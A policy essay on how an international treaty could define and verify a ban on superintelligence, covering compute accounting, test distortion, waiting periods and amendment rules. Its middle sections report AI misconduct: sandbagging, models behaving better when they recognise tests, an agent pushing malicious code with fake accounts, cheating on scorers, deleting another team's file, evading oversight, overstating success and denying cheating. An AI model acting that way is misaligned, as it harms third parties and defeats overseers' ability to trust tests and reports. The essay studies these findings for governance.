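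An illegally large training run is harder to detect when it is split between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several data centres of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. They suggest that each data centre keep a register of what its chips have done, so that inspectors can check that there are too few unaccounted-for chip-hours for a secret run. Sites that train a model together must also exchange a lot of data, so a treaty could require slow connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. These connections would still be fast enough for the group to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think these connection limits need only minor changes to existing technology, but that most of their other methods would take years to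 develop.

The hardest case is a developer who trains several specialist models, each under the limit, and links them with software. Adding up the compute used to train each model would not show what they can do together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, together did what none could have done alone. The treaty would have to count the compute behind the whole system, and developers would dispute what counts as one system.

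### What a government could do

Scher and Thiergart assume the most serious attempts to deceive inspectors would come from states with large budgets. A state can refuse access to a site, call it a military secret, and order its citizens not to talk. To find hidden projects, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. New chips could transmit their location, but a capable state might tamper with them.

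A state could also declare its second-best model and hide its best. The leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, so a state that submitted a model six months behind its best would look about seven points weaker than it was. Secure hardware could help show that the tested weights match those a developer trained or uses elsewhere, although existing chips may not withstand a determined government. This check can't reveal a better, undeclared model.

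States could distort a shared test openly. If a country's models were good at biology and poor at hacking, its diplomats could argue, perhaps sincerely, that hacking is the main danger. States could also press for a limit just above their own best model, much as the United States in 1974 accepted a yield limit that barely affected its own weapons programme.

Keeping the test's contents secret from every party would guard against these tactics, but a state accused of a breach will want to see the questions, answers and grading, often with good reason. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems, and physicists found the faults in their field's benchmarks the same way. A state that received only a score could not challenge the result in this way, and its allies would have little reason to believe the accusation.

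The inspectorate could disclose the disputed tasks after a finding and then retire them. That would be fair to the accused, but replacing the tasks would be slow when a single simulated network takes five months to build, and a state could contest findings mainly to use up the supply of tasks. A neutral panel could instead read the tasks on everyone's behalf, if the rivals could agree on its members. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. However, whoever approves the test code still has to understand what it measures.

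### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The evidence for awareness is much stronger than the evidence for sandbagging. In the clearest demonstration of sandbagging so far, from December 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research let models read that a high arithmetic score would lead their developers to remove that skill. Some of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on purpose. The experiment was artificial, but a treaty that banned models for high scores would create a similar incentive, and any model trained on the news could learn of it.

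The best recent evidence on awareness comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models connected to the internet. In ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

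Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. To test whether that belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from just before the attack, this time in a simulation, with edited notes about its earlier work. The edits added evidence that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked, usually described an attack as harmful and outside its task, but it attacked in every run even after 16 edits. When the notes also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

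The institute then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they also considered much more often that the challenge might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may behave well when they think they are being judged. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

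A hundred clean runs normally mean that the true rate of attacks is probably below about 3 per cent. But if a model recognizes the test in 90 of those runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other ten are informative, and ten clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 26 per cent. If the model recognizes every test, clean runs provide no evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

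Awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely if it expects no victims. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.5 scored zero mainly because it ran into practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model said it was in a simulation. For a treaty, such tests are therefore better evidence that a model breaks the rules than that it complies.

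### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate, 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes the 25 scenarios, in which cheating meant tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent that had been asked to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

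The spread in cheating rates suggests that capable models do not inevitably cheat heavily, since Google's own Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. It also means that inspectors can rely on an unaudited score much less for some models than for others.

The rates do not measure sandbagging, in which a model tries to look worse than it is. Cheating is usually an attempt to look better, and a model could do a lot of one and none of the other. A low rate might also partly reflect models recognizing the scenarios, and it does not necessarily apply to other tests. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in July the UK institute found attempted cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks. The two sets of figures don't conflict, because the institute tested older models on different tasks, but a treaty could not use either as a measure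 of a model's general honesty.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Held-out tests, whose contents developers have never seen, work fairly well against contamination. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. It found that models had been trained on some of the Pro test too, but less often, and that none could reproduce a complete fix. Gray Swan also keeps its tasks private to prevent contamination. Secrecy does little to stop a model from recognizing an unfamiliar test by its general style.

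Many models write out their reasoning, and inspectors can read it for signs of cheating or awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have analysed the Mythos 5 incident without this record. It is less reliable for detecting misconduct in the first place. Across the models they replayed, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. They also say that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions. Asking a model directly is no better, since most of the five models in the July tests would not admit to cheating (Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

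A test can detect cheating without relying on the model's own account by including a tempting shortcut and automatically recording when the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of programming tasks this way because human reviewers and AI judges can both miss cheating. The method reliably counts how often models use the planted shortcuts, but it can miss cheating by other means.

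Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so they might detect awareness of being tested that the model never writes down. Anthropic has begun to use them, and in its checks this awareness influenced at least one choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An inspector would need that estimate to correct a test result.

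Incident reports describe what models did when the consequences were real, but they cover only the incidents that somebody finds. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September and set up a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). These disclosures are encouraging, but a developer that might lose its model under a treaty would have less reason to search so widely.

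Records of ordinary use avoid much of the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents evading oversight in about 2 per cent, and of agents overstating their success in about another 2 per cent. But such records exist only once people have started using a model, which is too late for a ban meant to prevent its development.

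### Which measure is hardest to distort?

| Measure | Developers | States | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Divide the training, or shift work to run time | Hide chips | Have little influence, since the count starts before they exist |
| Log-perplexity | Submit a weakened base model | Argue for favourable text | Would have to predict badly on purpose |
| Capability index | Tune the model for or against the benchmarks | Argue over which benchmarks to include | Cheat or underperform |
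| Dangerous-capability tests | Train the model to fail, or choose the conditions | Withhold the best model, or dispute the tasks | Recognize the test, then cheat or underperform |

Compute is the measure least open to distortion, because falsifying it means hiding physical chips or the work they do, and many employees would know. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective against this kind of secret. Log-perplexity is easy to worsen without making the model less capable. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks is harder to shift than any single benchmark, and a developer who suppressed one skill would produce an odd pattern of results that inspectors could investigate.

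Capability tests are the most exposed to distortion, because developers, states and the models themselves can all affect them, and a false result may leave no physical trace. But they are also the most direct measure of danger. A developer can obey a compute limit and still build a dangerous model with better methods, so a treaty that relied only on compute, the hardest measure to falsify, would miss such models even if nobody hid anything.

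## Can the drafting make up for weak measurement?

Drafting cannot remove errors in the tests, but it can make a treaty depend less on test results and change who bears the consequences of the errors. Drafters can put the burden of proof on the developer, ban certain kinds of work instead of certain kinds of model, or require a waiting period before anyone uses any new model to build the next one. They can also include a quick procedure for changing thresholds that turn out to be wrong.

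### Who has to prove what?

A presumption clause lets an inspector prove something easy in place of something hard. Under Article II of MIRI's draft treaty, AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. The inspector has to count operations and check for a permit, but doesn't have to measure intelligence or prove what the developer intended.

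The authorization condition makes the clause fairer. A company that wants to train a very large driving model can ask for an exception, so the presumption applies only to developers who did not ask. Secrecy is some evidence of a forbidden aim, though people also skip permits because they expect a refusal. Because a developer's real intentions no longer matter, the clause also covers well-meaning companies, which an ordinary ban on bad purposes would miss.

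The European Union's AI Act has a milder version. The law presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, so the Act has some protection against false negatives too.

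MIRI's sentence, read literally, leaves no room for rebuttal. To see what difference that makes, suppose that developers train 40 models over a compute limit, of which four are dangerous and 36 are safe. If developers can rebut the presumption, suppose that half of the safe models and one of the dangerous ones get through. If inspectors have to prove danger instead, suppose that they succeed against two of the dangerous models and, wrongly, against three safe ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

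| Rule | Safe models banned | Dangerous models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 36 | 0 |
| The developer can rebut | 18 | 1 |
| Inspectors must prove danger | 3 | 2 |

The evidence in a rebuttal would come from the same weak tests, so the rule in the middle row is only as reliable as those tests. Under that rule, though, a doubtful result counts against the developer. That suits states that regard a missed danger as far worse than a mistaken ban, but others will find it intolerable. All three rules miss dangerous models below the limit.

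Presumptions are harder to defend when a defendant could go to prison. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down a presumption that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported, because possession did not reliably imply that knowledge. A prosecutor who had to prove an intention to build superintelligence could face the same objection if the only evidence was a FLOP count. National laws could avoid this by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the limit without a permit, and leaving superintelligence out of the definition of the offence. The treaty could still use the presumption between states, because no one would face prison as a result.

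### Banning the research

A treaty can also list forbidden work. *Article VIII* of the MIRI draft restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that raise capability or efficiency
- training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

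A research division within the treaty's agency would class each activity as "Controlled" or "Banned". Researchers may do controlled activities under monitoring, but nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research.

This approach does not depend on capability tests. An inspector can read a laboratory's proposals, interview its staff, and act before any model exists. The list also covers algorithmic progress, which would otherwise make a compute limit out of date within a few years.

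But the list is very broad. It would cover a chip that did the same work with half the electricity, even if a hospital wanted the chip only to run an old model. It would also cover a student's attempt to write a planning program from logical rules, since that is AI research outside machine learning. The division could class both as Controlled and approve them, but then the prohibition would depend on where officials put the boundary. *Article VIII* gives no test for where the boundary goes, and it lets officials redefine both the boundary and the restricted categories.

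In the first category, officials also have to judge whether an idea "would improve" a model, which its inventor often doesn't know until after the experiment. A list of activities therefore still requires officials to make a prediction, though a narrower one than whether a model could end civilization.

Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of restricted nuclear data, and American officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it claimed was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would probably raise that question again for a much larger group than bomb designers.

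*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's introduction to its draft treaty, calls many of the draft's numbers guesses that need more study and suggests that they might not belong in the treaty at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could do the same, although states would then sign before they knew how much it would restrict them.

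### Rules for how developers work

A milder design leaves the research legal and regulates how people do it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development process in ways outsiders can verify and audit. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the summer's accidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites had not been released, so rules about releases could not have helped. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

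A rule of this kind might bar agents under test from sharing a server they can write to, or require a laboratory to stop a test and report it if an agent reaches the internet without permission. An inspector could check compliance with both from records. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. A duty to stop and report would have applied then, whatever anyone thought of the model's abilities.

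Biology offers an encouraging precedent for writing rules before anyone has measured the risks. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Sixteen months later, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. It relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The definitions worked because laboratories could tell which kind of experiment they were doing and whether they met the containment requirements.

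AI laboratories can't sort their experiments so neatly, because a training run may produce abilities its designers did not plan. A more serious limit for a ban is that a careful company could follow every process rule and still build superintelligence. For anyone who thinks no present method could make such a system safe, these rules can usefully supplement a prohibition but can't replace it.

### Safeguards before the next step

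Several companies now favour gates, which are points where development must stop until some condition holds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Brockman, calls for both a gate and limits on how far AI surpasses people. It proposes that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

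He has a point about the present text, which leaves both the thresholds and "sufficient" undefined. But the design is worth taking seriously because it changes what people have to measure. At a gate, the developer tries to show that its safeguards work, whereas under an ordinary ban an inspector tries to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI would begin with monitorability, roughly how well people can see what a model is doing and why.

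That may be easier to test than danger, because evaluators can make their own examples of misconduct. They could plant 300 attempts at sabotage in a laboratory's records and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch all 300, they probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar attempts. But a model concealing sabotage might use methods the evaluators had not imagined, and the test would not cover those.

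A broader demonstration is much harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear reactors is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A treaty that demanded aviation's standard today would in effect be a ban, and a treaty with a lower standard would need an official to decide how much rigor is enough.

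Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. He still thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier for an inspector to measure.

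### What would "significantly greater" mean?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes requiring a company that trains a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people understanding or taking part.

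This rule would appeal to a lawyer because it is mostly about dates and access. An inspector could look up which models the company's researchers used last month and when the company finished training them. The inspector would not have to decide whether AI research is "automated", a question to which Google DeepMind gave two different answers within two months.

The problem is the phrase "significantly greater". Suppose the law defines it as a gain of three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly less than the leading models gain in 90 days. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3.25 points either side of its score. If two models have intervals that wide and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 4.6 points either way, so the index could not reliably detect the gain that the law specifies.

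Setting the threshold at a larger gain makes it easier to measure whether a model has crossed it, but also makes the waiting period easier to avoid. With a threshold of five points, a laboratory could move its researchers to a model four points better every three or four months and never have to wait. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, so that the second four-point step would count as eight points and trigger a wait.

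Drafters would also have to say whose model is the baseline. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If that means the world's frontier, a second-place laboratory could greatly improve on its own previous model and use the new one at once.

The simplest remedy is to drop the comparison and apply the same waiting period to every new set of weights. The inspector then needs only a date and a way to identify the weights. However, a trivial repair to a model would be delayed as long as a breakthrough. The treaty could avoid this by exempting small amounts of further training, but even small amounts can matter.

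Critics doubt that the wait would buy enough time, even under the strict reading. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, based their estimate on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. The estimated delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies to more than one AI model, but not much longer because researchers keep working with their best older one, which is only slightly behind. Lifland used the same forecasting model, so his results are not independent of theirs. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every incremental improvement would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

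According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days, which could grow. Gould and Bostock put the resulting delay at 37 days. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes six more generations of models between the start of the feedback loop and the most dangerous systems, which would bring the total wait to 84 days. He finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

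Amodei once suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An advantage of the design is that a treaty's drafters could lengthen the wait to six months just by agreeing on the number, without changing the definition.

### How fast can a treaty change its numbers?

States will have to revise whatever limits they choose. Ordinary amendment is too slow, because under the usual rule an amendment binds only the states that accept it. States adopted an amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material in July 2005, but it did not enter into force until May 2016.

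The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening the timetable on a chemical the treaty already controls. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notice. To control a new group of chemicals, the parties must adopt an amendment and ratify it.

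Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals passes if the executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The change takes effect 180 days after notice of approval.

| Change | Proposed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal amendment to control hydrofluorocarbons | 2009 | October 2016 | January 2019 |
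| Montreal adjustment to end hydrochlorofluorocarbons sooner | March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 |
| Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons lists | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 |

Even the quickest of these took 14 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about 15-fold in 14 months and about 46-fold in the 20 months it took to list the Novichoks. If it falls threefold a year, it falls about fourfold and sixfold over the same periods. If an AI treaty copied the ozone rules, each new limit would be well out of date by the time it took effect.

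The split between adjustments and amendments would also suit AI badly. Ozone negotiators mostly had to tighten limits on known chemicals, while AI developers keep finding new ways to increase capability, such as longer reasoning at run time. If the parties could quickly change only the numbers, they would need a slower amendment to cover each new method.

MIRI would let a small body change nearly everything. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would start with an executive council of the United States and China. They limit the number of states involved so that the council can respond quickly. *Article VIII* lets the agency's technical secretariat modify the research categories under a general process in Article III, and sets no deadline of its own. The two governments could act within days if they agree, but if the council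 needs both votes and they disagree, the thresholds stay the same while algorithms improve.

The treaty could set the default so that a deadlock does less damage. For example, the compute limit could fall by a fixed percentage every three months unless the council voted to stop it. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to find the votes, instead of one that wanted a tighter limit. The formula would sometimes be needlessly strict and sometimes too slow, so the agency would also need an emergency power to respond to sudden discoveries.

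Many governments will object to giving officials that much power, and courts may too. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. It ruled this way partly because the opposite reading would raise doubts about whether Congress may hand lawmaking to an international body. Congress might therefore have to turn each change into national law, or authorize an American agency to do so, and either would take time.

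Article IV of the draft shows why critics worry. The agency could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, until it considered the run safe. It could also extend its review without limit, though states could appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or its executive council. "Worrisome" is broad enough to cover both sabotage and harmless quirks. Some discretion is unavoidable when nobody knows which signs will matter, but an emergency pause could at least expire after a few months unless the council renewed it and published its reasons.

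States can avoid most updates to a treaty by writing it in general terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, took this approach. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says its flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust. But he expects its exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Those are the two areas in which anyone would build superintelligence.

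### Who does the measuring?

Better access could make weak tests more useful, because an evaluator inside a laboratory can see experiments, internal models and early warnings that do not appear in any benchmark. The two leading American companies began offering this access in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information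 and ask for delays.

These terms are unusually generous for a private company, but they are far from treaty inspection. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can neither choose the examiner nor end the arrangement, whereas here the company grants the access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would fix part of this problem inside the United States. It would not satisfy Beijing, which has no reason to trust an American nonprofit that was given access by an American company.

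Rival states would need to help choose the inspectors and have a legal right of entry that covers models a company never plans to release. They would also want to see the evidence behind a finding. A redaction that protects a trade secret from competitors could hide a violation from another government, so someone other than the accused company would have to approve each one. A company's right to ask for delay would also be a problem if the dangerous model's waiting period was about to end.

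Inspectors with this much access could steal the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar fear through "managed access", which lets a state cover up equipment unrelated to the inspection. That works less well for AI, because inspectors need to examine the weights and training methods, which are what the state wants to keep secret. MIRI's *Article IV* lets the agency obtain copies of a model during training, but bars it from sharing information about a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case the information goes to all the parties. States would be relying on the agency's computer security, which an AI model might now be able to breach.

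### What would the world give up?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would forgo beneficial AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets through verification. They also accept that it creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He moved from biology to AI because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

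None of these reasons is about definitions, so all of them would apply even to a perfectly clear ban. His own plan still needs someone to decide when a model is significantly more capable, so it faces the same drafting problem. But mistakes would do less harm under his plan. If an agency wrongly decides that a model is significantly better, the company can't use it in research for 90 days, but patients can still benefit from it during that time. Under a permanent ban, the same mistake could deprive them of the model altogether.

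Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any deal. They note that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. This also gives each country a strong reason to cheat, and clever drafting does little to change that.

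### A layered definition

A treaty can combine these devices. The following sketch pairs a general prohibition with rules an inspector can apply, and puts every number in an annex. The numbers are only for illustration.

1. No state may build, or let anyone build, AI that could permanently take control from humanity. "AI" includes any tools and other models connected to it.
2. If anyone trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without a permit, the parties presume a breach of clause 1. The count includes the training of any model whose outputs the developer used. The developer's state has 60 days to rebut the presumption, and nobody may run the model until it succeeds.
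3. If a finished model's best estimate on an agreed capability index is above 150, the developer must declare it. Inspectors from at least two rival states test it before anyone uses it.
4. No new set of weights may help to improve later models until 90 days after the developer declares it. The developer must also show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its monitors catch at least 95 per cent of planted misconduct.
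5. The agency may tighten the annex on 30 days' notice, but the change lapses after six months unless the council confirms it. Only the council may loosen the annex. No change applies to earlier acts.

Suppose a company trains a model called Kestrel with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, using the outputs of a much larger model that took 3 × 10²⁵. Kestrel's own run is well under the limit, but clause 2 also counts the larger model's training compute, which puts Kestrel over. The company asked for a permit and got one, so there is no presumption against it.

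Kestrel scores 152 on the index, with an interval from 148 to 156. Clause 3 uses the best estimate, so the inspectors test Kestrel. It takes over a hardened network in two of ten attempts and does poorly in biology. One inspector finds this alarming and the other doesn't, but neither can show that Kestrel could take control from humanity, so Clause 1 doesn't prohibit it and a hospital may start using it. People who expect the worst from such models would call this a false negative, and nobody could prove them wrong with the tests available today.

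The company also wants Kestrel to help design its successor. The company's monitors catch 270 of 300 planted acts of sabotage, which is too few. After repairs they catch 290, or nearly 97 per cent, but monitors that fall short of the standard would still have more than a 5 per cent chance of doing that well. At a later attempt they catch 292 and pass. The company must still wait until day 90, and its researchers keep using an older model until then.

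If the company had trained Kestrel without a permit, the case would be shorter. Inspectors would need the chip records and the origin of the training data. The company's government would then have 60 days to prove that the model was safe, and would probably fail for the same reason that the inspectors could not prove it dangerous.

Suppose another developer finds a better training method and makes an equally capable model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, without a larger model to learn from. The developer needs no permit. Clause 3 requires it to declare the model's score, but a dishonest developer could keep quiet, since about a hundred chips in a shipping container could do the training in three months at full speed. The agency could lower the compute limit on 30 days' notice, but only after somebody told it about the method.
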